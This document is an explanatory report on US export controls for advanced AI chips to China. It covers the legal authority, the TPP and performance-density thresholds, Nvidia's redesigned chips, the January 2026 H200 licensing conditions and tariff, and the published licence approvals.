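# Export controls on advanced AI chips: the rules, the industry's opposition and proposals for government control built into the hardware

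## What are AI accelerators, and how does the United States control their export?

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the calculations used in artificial intelligence quickly. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed for video games. The best-known sellers are the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China. It has since extended the requirement to more countries, to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere and, in November 2026, to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules.

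### What the chips do

A neural network is a very long list of numbers, called parameters. To run it, a computer multiplies them with an input and adds up the results, layer after layer. Few of the multiplications within a layer depend on one another, so a chip can do many of them at once. An AI accelerator has thousands of simple arithmetic units working in parallel, which makes it much faster at this than an ordinary processor with a few dozen units that are more versatile. Accelerators sit next to stacks of very fast memory so that the numbers reach the arithmetic units in time.

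Training a model means adjusting its parameters until it predicts its training data well. A common estimate is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) of text. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H200, an accelerator from 2024, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in theory and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so one chip would need some 9,500 years. A hundred thousand chips would need about five weeks, if they can exchange intermediate results fast enough. Developers therefore link thousands of accelerators over special high-speed networks, inside one data centre or a few.

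Running a finished model, or inference, is less demanding than training. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token, on a group of chips just large enough to hold the model in memory. The trillion-parameter model above would fit on about fifteen H200s. The total computation can still be enormous, because it grows with the number of users and the length of the answers, but an operator can spread it over many separate sites. A shortage of chips therefore limits both how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it afterwards.

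A developer can do all this without owning the chips or even being in the same country as them. A cloud company keeps the accelerators in its own building and rents out time on them. The customer sends in data and code over the internet and downloads the trained model as a file. Export law was built around shipments, so it is hard to apply when no chip crosses a border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the reason for the bureau's newest controls.

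### The law behind the controls

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's annual defence bill. The Act covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers from one user to another within a foreign country. It also covers some activities of Americans anywhere in the world.

Congress began the Act with a statement of policy, now in the U.S. Code, that supporters of both tighter and looser controls can cite. Officials are to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, and to preserve the "qualitative military superiority of the United States". But they may do so "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy", and they must keep checking that the controls do not damage American technological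 leadership, which in Congress's view depends on American firms competing in world markets. Congress added that controls imposed by one country alone are generally less effective when buyers can get the same items elsewhere. A closing clause allows BIS to use its authority only to further all of these objectives.

The Act also lets BIS put a rule into force before collecting comments, and BIS has done this with most of the chip rules. Companies complained about the first one, asking for more notice and a later start. BIS replied in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

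### One export, step by step

Suppose a company in Malaysia orders ten thousand Nvidia accelerators for a new data centre. Nvidia designs the chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and the finished servers may go from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. US law still applies to them under the foreign direct product rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* sets out two ways a foreign-made item can fall under US export law. The item may be the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, such as a chip design program, or it may come from a plant in which some essential piece of equipment is itself the direct product of American technology. Nearly every advanced chip plant uses American tools somewhere, so the second route covers even chips that no American company designed.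 An accelerator must also belong to one of the controlled classes and be going to a destination the rule covers. The 2024 text listed groups of countries, plus certain companies anywhere in the world. The rule now applies worldwide, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

When an item falls under US export law, the exporter has to work out whether it needs a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going, who is buying it and what they will use it for.

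The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first of the chip rules, added two entries to the list of controlled goods: 3A090 for high-performance chips, and 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. Buyers therefore can't avoid the controls by ordering the chips already built into servers. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on a calculated measure of its processing power.

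Whether a chip needs a licence also depends on its destination. The rules are strictest for Macau and for Country Group D:5, the American list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China and, for export purposes, Hong Kong. Malaysia is not in that group, and for a while a shipment there might have needed no licence, but since 19 November 2026 it has needed one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) names Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as places with a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that a legally exported chip moves on to a buyer or country that is not allowed to have it. If the Malaysian company had an American parent, the exporter would not need a licence under this country rule, provided it met certain reporting requirements.

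BIS considers the location of a buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent company, the one at the top of the chain of ownership, as well as the buyer's own address. It treats a Malaysian firm with a parent in Beijing much as it would treat a Chinese firm. BIS added this test in the 2023 rule. Without it, a Chinese group could have placed its orders through a foreign subsidiary.

The exporter also has to check the Entity List, on which BIS names organisations it considers a threat. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to affiliates of those organisations, then suspended the change. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. For now, an unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company can avoid the Entity List's restrictions but still fail the headquarters test for accelerators.

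The intended use is the last factor to consider before the decision. Some uses trigger a licence requirement by themselves, including work on supercomputers in China and, since November 2026, renting significant computing power to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. These controls generally depend on what the exporter knows. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking.

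If the answers show that an export needs a licence, the exporter applies to BIS, which decides together with other departments such as Defense, State and Energy. The outcome depends heavily on the review policy BIS has announced for that kind of export. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant shows exceptional reasons, whereas under case-by-case review they judge the application on its merits. The 2022 rule put most applications for China under a presumption of denial. In January 2026 BIS moved chips of the H200's class to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, subject to a long list of conditions. BIS wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that it expected about a hundred more applications a year as a result, because companies are more likely to apply when there is no presumption of denial.

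Since the change, a Chinese company ordering H200s from the United States for a data centre in China can get case-by-case review, but its Malaysian subsidiary still faces a presumption of denial for the same chips.

### Licences, location reports and off-switches

Besides requiring a licence, a government can attach other conditions to a chip, and much of the current dispute concerns two of them, location reporting and a remote off-switch. Under a licence requirement, the government decides before the chip leaves whether a particular buyer may have it and on what terms. Location reporting lets the exporter or the government learn where the chip is after delivery, but not affect what it does. A remote off-switch could let someone disable the chip remotely, even against its owner's wishes.

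The controls described so far rely on licences. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would add checks after delivery. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has diverted them (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The term is broad enough to cover both verifying a chip's location by exchanging signals with it over a network and periodic visits by an auditor.

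### The stated reasons

BIS explained its aims most fully in the October 2022 rule. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, and to improve autonomous military systems for electronic warfare, radar and signals intelligence. It said China was also using such computers to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. BIS was also concerned about surveillance of citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

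These worries are mostly military, but BIS did not simply forbid sales to the Chinese military. Part of the reason is in the same document, where BIS explains its limits on Americans' help to Chinese chipmakers. Older controls generally applied only when the American involved knew of a forbidden use. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defence industry, makes that hard to know. If a seller cannot tell a civilian customer from a military one, controlling the item itself looks more attractive, though it also blocks a good deal of ordinary commerce.

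AI models moved closer to the centre in October 2023, when BIS argued that models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons and surveillance systems. The November 2026 rule has a longer list of threats: weapons of mass destruction, conventional weapons, "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", theft of algorithms and disinformation. (Its text has "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier rules had "artificial intelligence", because Executive Order 14434 replaced the term in federal documents.)

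Keeping the American lead in AI is the most flexible of the official reasons. BIS cited the need to maintain technological leadership when it tightened the controls in 2023, and "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence" when it loosened them in January 2026. The two decisions do not contradict each other outright, since a country's lead can depend both on what its rivals lack and on what its own companies earn. But the aim alone does not determine whether to tighten or loosen a rule.

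### The main events

Morrison Foerster describe the controls as having expanded "in fits and starts", which fits the sequence:

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China.
- October 2023: BIS redraws the technical line, adds countries and starts looking at buyers' headquarters and ultimate parents.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme for the whole world with three tiers of countries.
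- May 2025: BIS, now under President Trump, announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips going to China and Macau.
- November 2026: BIS extends licensing to large-scale remote access, adds five countries and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2026: the House's final text of the annual defence bill includes three new export control bills.

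### Who is involved

BIS does not always write the rules it signs. According to BIS, officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November 2026 rule and directed its release. The President has also made some of the largest decisions personally. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

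Congress has lately wanted stricter controls than the White House. The administration had held back from significant new curbs when a House committee advanced a group of bipartisan bills in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026). Three bills are now part of the defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act deals with the diversion of chips, and the Match Act with chipmaking equipment. As of 9 December, Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

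Nvidia has the most at stake among the sellers, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued for looser controls. In 2025 the company led a lobbying campaign, with White House support, that got an earlier measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill. AMD sells a rival to the H200, the MI325X, under the same rules. Cloud companies buy accelerators and rent them out, and they now have to find out who owns their customers. American AI developers compete for the same chips, so BIS requires exporters of H200-class chips to certify that sales to China will not delay domestic orders.

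On the other side, Chinese developers and cloud companies want the chips. The Chinese government does not always want them to buy American chips, because it also wants a domestic chip industry, but it still objects to the controls. Chinese officials denounced the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

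Other governments have little formal say, although the system depends on them. Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip plants need, and much of the rented computing power is in Southeast Asia. In the November rule, BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Its response could include import restrictions and new licence requirements for those countries' chip purchases.

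## Which chips are restricted, and how is the line calculated?

Since October 2023, the main test has been total processing performance (TPP), which exporters calculate from the speed on a chip's data sheet. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, whatever its other features. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800. A chip below 4,800 can still fall under the controls if its performance is high for its silicon area. Since January 2026, a separate threshold has determined which restricted chips can get case-by-case review for China.

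### Total processing performance

Engineers call one multiplication plus the addition that follows it a multiply-accumulate. In its October 2023 rule the Bureau of Industry and Security built its formula on how many of these a chip can do:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because chipmakers conventionally count a multiplication and an addition as two operations. The doubled figure is therefore normally the one on the data sheet, listed as TOPS for whole numbers or TFLOPS for floating-point numbers. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers that the chip multiplies. If a chip has several processing units, the exporter adds up their results.

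Chips usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying the rate by the bit length puts both on the same scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

The data sheet for Nvidia's H200 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That speed requires "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips part of the work because the developer has set half of the model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern. BIS counts only dense operations, which don't use the shortcut, so the relevant speed is half as high, 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The 16-bit speed, 989.5 trillion, gives the same TPP when 989.5 is multiplied by 16.

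The 2022 version of the measure was less clear. Exporters had to use the bit length of an operation's longest input or output, and a chip that multiplies 8-bit numbers may well keep its running total in 32 bits. Companies complained that there were several ways to calculate the measure, and in 2023 BIS limited the bit length to that of the inputs.

Anyone can calculate a chip's TPP from its published specifications, which is a large part of the measure's appeal. But it is crude, because it describes a theoretical peak that no real program reaches and doesn't reflect the speed gained by using shorter numbers. A developer who finds a way to train in 8 bits instead of 16 gets twice as many operations from an H200, while the chip's TPP stays the same.

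A chip plant that manufactures another company's design also can't rely on a brochure to classify the chip, and has to trust the customer's description. In such cases, BIS presumes that certain advanced chips belong in the most restricted class. According to Morrison Foerster, the agency narrowed the ways plants and packaging companies can rebut that presumption in November 2026, when the designer is not on its approved or authorised lists.

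### October 2022: fast chips with fast links

The Bureau of Industry and Security's first rule restricted a chip only if it scored 4,800 or more on the early version of TPP and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions and excluding the connection to memory. The second condition made sense for training, which needs fast links between chips. Both thresholds are close to the specifications of the A100, Nvidia's leading accelerator from 2020, which performs 624 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second (a TPP of 4,992) and has links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

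A chip was restricted only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the rule by falling below either threshold, and it chose to reduce link speed. Within weeks it was offering the A800, an A100 with links of 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was the newer H100 with links cut from 900 to 400. Both kept their full 8-bit speed, so the H800 still had more than three times the threshold TPP, yet it was legal to sell to China. A software limit that the buyer could undo would not have been enough, because BIS's rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links.

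Slower links between chips slow a job down whenever the chips have to wait for one another. Developers can recover some of the lost time by keeping the chips that exchange the most data in the same server, or by sending one set of results while the chip calculates the next. A job that fits on a single chip loses no time. A year later BIS wrote, without naming products, that some chips outside the controls offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

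### October 2023: performance and density

BIS then dropped interconnect bandwidth as a test, as the National Law Review noted, and made a TPP of 4,800 enough by itself. That caught the A800 and the H800. It also added a second measure for less powerful chips:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and its area is in square millimetres. The calculation counts only logic dies with non-planar transistors, which are the three-dimensional type in modern processors. A maker therefore can't lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap silicon with older, planar transistors.

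BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several small ones. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 and a die of 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of 19.4. If Nvidia cut that die into quarters, each would have a TPP just under 4,000, low enough to pass the main test. Each would still have a density of 19.4, though, and four of them could do roughly the work of the original.

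The October 2023 thresholds for data-centre chips were:

| TPP | Performance density | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a (most restricted) |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a (most restricted) |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| Other combinations | | Outside 3A090 |

The Bureau of Industry and Security created a lighter procedure for 3A090.b chips. An exporter could notify the bureau and ship to China without a licence if officials raised no objection within 25 days.

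Chips that the maker neither designs nor markets for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS said it did not want the lower bands to catch more and more of these chips as they improved. Nvidia's RTX 4090, the best gaming card of the time, was already above the limit, with a TPP of about 5,300. Nvidia made a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese data centres. It performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a performance score of 296 × 8 = 2,368. This is just under 2,400, so the 1.6 density limit does not apply. But it is over 1,600, so the density must stay below 3.2, which requires a die larger than 2,368 ÷ 3.2 = 740 square millimetres. The H20 uses the same 814-square-millimetre die as the H100, which gives a density of 2.9.

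Nvidia met the limits by leaving most of the arithmetic capacity on a large, expensive die unused. The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP. Nvidia had little room to raise that figure, because a chip with a TPP above 2,400 must have a performance density under 1.6. That takes more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, and chipmaking machines can't normally print a single die much larger than 850 square millimetres. The density rule thus allowed a product for the Chinese market but made it wasteful to build.

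### Why memory bandwidth matters

Link speed and memory speed did not count in the 2023 test, so Nvidia did not have to reduce either for the H20. The chip has the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, and it reads from its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the 3,350 that Nvidia lists for the H100.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from the memory beside it. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch essentially all of the model's parameters. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes. With one user, the H100 can read through them about 48 times a second and the H20 about 57 times, so the H20 is faster here. The speed of arithmetic hardly matters, because each token takes around 140 billion operations and even the H20 could do that 2,100 times a second if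 the data arrived in time.

Operators avoid this waste by serving many users together, so that the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them for everyone's next token. In this example the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic capacity at about 37 simultaneous users, and the H100 at about 295. The H100 is also much better at reading long prompts and at training, because both involve processing many words together. But each user's conversation produces intermediate results that the chip has to store and fetch again for every new token, and users can't share them. Memory therefore matters more as conversations and answers get longer.

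The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and reads it 1.4 times as fast. In preliminary tests by Nvidia, the H200 ran Llama 2, a model with 70 billion parameters, 1.9 times as fast as the H100, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, 1.6 times as fast. Part of the gain came from the larger memory, which let the H200 handle 32 requests at once in the Llama test, while the H100 handled only 8. Nvidia sells these chips and the workloads suit the H200, but the results still show that chips with the same TPP can differ greatly in usefulness.

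The US government came to a similar view. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China after all, along with any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. It relented within months, but the next threshold it set included memory.

### January 2026: room for the H200

To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip bound for China must have a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the type of memory that holds the model. BIS's definition in the Federal Register covers memory in the same package as the processor, memory outside it, and anything else the maker has not already counted as interconnect, so moving some of the memory elsewhere would not lower the total.

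The H200 is well within the limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. AMD rates its MI325X at about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of 2,615 × 8 = 20,920, within half a per cent of the limit. Its memory bandwidth is 6,000 GB/s. BIS named both chips as examples and seems to have set the limits so that both would fit.

Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip of the Blackwell generation, fails both tests. It does about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 36,000, and reads memory at about 8,000 gigabytes per second. Its 4-bit mode doubles the number of operations and halves the bit length, which leaves the TPP at 36,000. (Blackwell gaming cards are far less powerful.)

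The table compares the chips by the makers' figures, rounded in places. Bandwidths are in gigabytes per second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Link bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | 4,992 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 900 |
| Nvidia H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | 400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | 900 |
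| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 6,000 | 900 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | 1,800 |

### Is a fixed line a good idea?

One objection to a published threshold is that chipmakers can design chips to stay under it, as Nvidia did with the A800, the H800, the RTX 4090 D and the H20. How much that matters depends on how much performance they have to give up. The A800 had a third less link speed than the A100 but the same arithmetic performance, so the 2022 threshold achieved rather little. The H20 had 85% less arithmetic performance than the H100. If the aim was to hold back training, as BIS mostly described it in 2023, the H20 looks more like a success for the rule than a failure. It was a much worse result for anyone who also worried about how many people, or how many military users, a finished model could serve.

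The January 2026 rule is harder to design around. According to the Federal Register summary, it covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Exporters must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch, and the total computing power they send to China in a given product may be no more than half of what they have sold in the United States. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have no US sales to count toward that limit.

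By my calculations, the threshold's age is a bigger problem. A total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 was 96% of an A100's, but it is 30% of an H200's and 13% of a B200's.

The rule became stricter relative to the best American chips, though nobody decided that it should. Whether this is a fault depends on the rule's purpose. BIS would have to raise the line with each generation of chips to keep Chinese developers a set distance behind American ones, but could leave it unchanged if the aim were to deny them a particular military capability, although better algorithms keep increasing what a given chip can do. The 21,000 line will become stricter in the same way, and permission to buy an H200 will be worth less each year.

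Defenders of a per-chip line can argue that the alternatives are harder to check. A limit on total computing power would be closer to what matters, since seven H20s can stand in for one H200, but somebody would have to add up purchases through different sellers, subsidiaries and middlemen. Limits on end use are hard to check because, as BIS said in 2022, a seller often can't tell a civilian customer in China from a military one.

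BIS has also tried to limit the size of clusters. Its 2022 definition of a supercomputer, which JD Supra quotes, is a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. That is roughly the volume of a room 20 metres square and 3 metres high. About 1,500 H200s would reach the 64-bit figure, but whether they count as a supercomputer can depend on how far apart the operator puts the racks. The control also depends on what the exporter knows, and a company that sells 500 chips may not know what else is in the building or what the operator will add next year.

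BIS now uses both approaches. Its November 2026 rule on rented chips limits total TPP across a data centre to 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Checking that total requires the operator's records, whereas an exporter can check a single chip against its data sheet before shipping it.

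## On what terms may Chinese companies buy American accelerators?

A company in China may buy an Nvidia H200 or an AMD MI325X if the exporter gets a licence from BIS. BIS reviews the application case by case if the exporter meets nine conditions. The chip must also pass through the United States, which charges a 25% tariff on it. Stronger chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, still face a presumption of denial. Between December 2025 and May 2026, BIS approved the sale of almost 880,000 chips to Chinese companies. Far fewer have arrived, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

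### From the H20 to the H200

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. BIS can impose such a requirement by letter to a single company, without publishing a rule. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia had built and ordered large stocks of the H20, which few customers elsewhere wanted, so it took a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter. It also reported that it had been unable to ship $2.5 billion worth of H20s, and expected to lose another $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

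The government changed its mind in July. Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to trade talks over Chinese rare-earth magnets. The first licences followed in August, after Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed that the government would get 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20%. AMD accepted the same 15% share for the MI308, its chip for the Chinese market.

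This arrangement can have raised very little money. Nvidia told investors at the end of August that officials expected 15% or more of the revenue, but that the government had published no regulation requiring it. Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025. A 15% share of that would be $7.5 million.

In December 2025 Trump offered China the H200, this time for a 25% share. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP. The offer came after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Trump said the offer did not include Blackwell chips.

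### What an exporter has to promise

BIS turned the announcement into a rule on 15 January 2026. Case-by-case review applies only to shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. Shipments directly from TSMC in Taiwan still face a presumption of denial.

Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from a customer in the United States. This requirement covers orders for any advanced chip the exporter sells, so Nvidia could not send H200s to China if doing so held up Blackwell deliveries in Texas. The exporter must also certify that the Chinese orders will not take up foundry capacity that would otherwise be used to make similar or better chips for American users.

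The foundry condition could be very strict or restrict almost nothing. TSMC makes the H200 and the Blackwell chips with closely related processes, so almost any new batch of H200s could in principle have been a batch of Blackwells. An exporter with finished H200s in stock can easily answer this objection, but one that places new orders has to argue that the capacity would otherwise have been idle. The condition also leaves out high-bandwidth memory, which both generations need, so a memory shortage would matter only if it delayed an American order.

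Shipments to China and Macau are also capped at 50% of shipments to customers in the United States for use there. If Nvidia has shipped 1,000,000 H200s to US customers for domestic use, it may send up to 500,000 to China and Macau. If it has already sent 400,000, its next application can cover at most 100,000. The Federal Register text states the cap in TPP instead of chips, but the result is the same for identical chips. A million H200s have a combined TPP of about 15.8 billion, so the cap is about 7.9 billion, the combined TPP of 500,000 H200s.

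The American total goes back to the product's first commercial sale, so Nvidia could count all its H200 sales from 2024 and 2025 on the day the rule took effect. Each product also has its own cap, so Nvidia could apply to sell H100s as well, up to half the number it has shipped in the United States. The caps therefore don't limit China's total computing power to a fixed fraction of America's. They do tighten as American customers move to newer chips, because the H200 allowance then stops growing.

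Other conditions concern who will use the chips. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use, and that no military user or company on the Entity List will have access to them, including over a network. It must also obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer checks and send it to BIS with a description of the site's physical security.

If the buyer plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended remote users who are located, or have a parent company, in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. For a Chinese cloud company, this could be most of its customers. The buyer must agree not to share the parameters of a model trained on the chips with any user not named in the licence application, unless BIS gives permission. Read literally, this would stop a Chinese cloud company from releasing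 such a model for anyone to download, the way Alibaba has released many of its Qwen models.

Finally, an independent laboratory must test every shipment in the United States before it leaves. The laboratory picks a sample and checks its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth against the application. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter must then find another before it can use case-by-case review again.

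These tests would catch a chip that is faster than its paperwork states. They can't show who uses the chip later, and for that the rule relies mostly on the foreign buyer's promises. BIS says it will routinely check that the certifications are accurate, using whatever methods it finds appropriate, but the conditions include no inspection after delivery. An exporter may get a case-by-case decision by committing to submit its certification before export, so an approval doesn't prove that the exporter has already met every condition.

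### A tariff in place of a fee

The Constitution says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has applied this strictly. In *United States v. U.S. Shoe Corp.* (1998), it ruled that the government could not collect a harbour charge of 0.125% of a cargo's value on exports. The government had called the charge a user fee, but the Court held that a user fee must match the service provided, and that a cargo's value is a poor measure of how much an exporter uses a harbour. A charge of 15% of Nvidia's revenue would be even harder to present as the price of a service.

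The Export Control Reform Act is a second obstacle. It forbids fees in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of a licence application.

When reporters asked about the 15% share in August 2025, the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the Commerce Department was still working out its legality and mechanics. The companies' agreement to pay is not a very convincing defence if they could not get a licence otherwise. A better argument is that the constitutional ban may not cover H20s shipped directly from Taiwan to China, because they were never exported from an American state, though the statute's ban on fees covers those shipments too.

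For the H200, the administration used a tariff instead. On 14 January 2026, the day before the BIS rule took effect, Trump put a 25% tariff on imports of a narrow class of chips that included the H200 and the MI325X. He used a 1962 law that lets the President restrict imports for national security. Chips for American data centres and several other domestic uses were exempt, so the tariff applied mainly to chips bound for China. Exporters must bring these chips into the United States because the case-by-case policy covers only exports from there and the laboratory must test them there. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes routing the chips through the United States as a way for the government to collect its 25%.

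On paper, the tariff is a tax on imports, separate from the export licence. Opponents can reply that it is an export tax collected early, because it falls almost entirely on goods that are about to leave the country again. Customs law often refunds duty on re-exported goods, and if it did so here the tariff would raise almost nothing. I think the government's legal position is stronger than it was with the 15% share, though a court might still treat the tariff as an export tax. Someone with standing would have to sue first, and the obvious plaintiffs, the companies that pay the tariff, may be reluctant to do so because they want the licences.

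The 25% payment is also open to a policy objection, whether or not it is legal. If H200s in China endanger American security, the payment does not reduce the danger, and it gives the government a financial reason to approve more sales.

### What BIS approved and what arrived

Licence applications are normally confidential. On 19 November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish BIS's records on Nvidia and AMD chips for China. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

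EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists approvals for seven corporate groups, which together account for about 65% of the total:

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | None listed |
| DiDi | None listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | None listed | 75,000 |
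| Baidu | 43,000 | None listed |
| BYD | 4,000 | None listed |

The figure of 75,000 chips comes up so often that it appears to be a limit for each buyer and seller. With that many H200s, a developer could train the hypothetical trillion-parameter model from the start of this report in about seven weeks.

The AMD column adds up to 300,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with the 50% cap. If they are all MI325Xs, AMD could deliver them only after shipping at least 600,000 MI325Xs to American customers. BIS may have approved more chips than it expected AMD to ship, or some of the approvals may be for another product.

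The committee objected most to the names of the buyers. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and their approvals come to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, said this called into question whether Commerce had done any serious security review. However, the list mainly restricts the Pentagon's own contracts, and BIS has a separate definition of a military user. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, also reported that the Pentagon added some of the buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The approvals therefore did not necessarily break the January rule, but they show how much it leaves to officials' judgement.

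Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The Commerce Department publicly responded to the criticism by saying that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

McGuire also spoke of chips "shipped" to military companies, but the tables, dated 11 May, list the sales as approved but not shipped. Reuters reported that month that no H200s had arrived. In July Kessler told the committee that deliveries had begun but were "very few". Several large Chinese internet companies have since received about 10,000 H200s each, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The training run above would take almost a year on 10,000 H200s.

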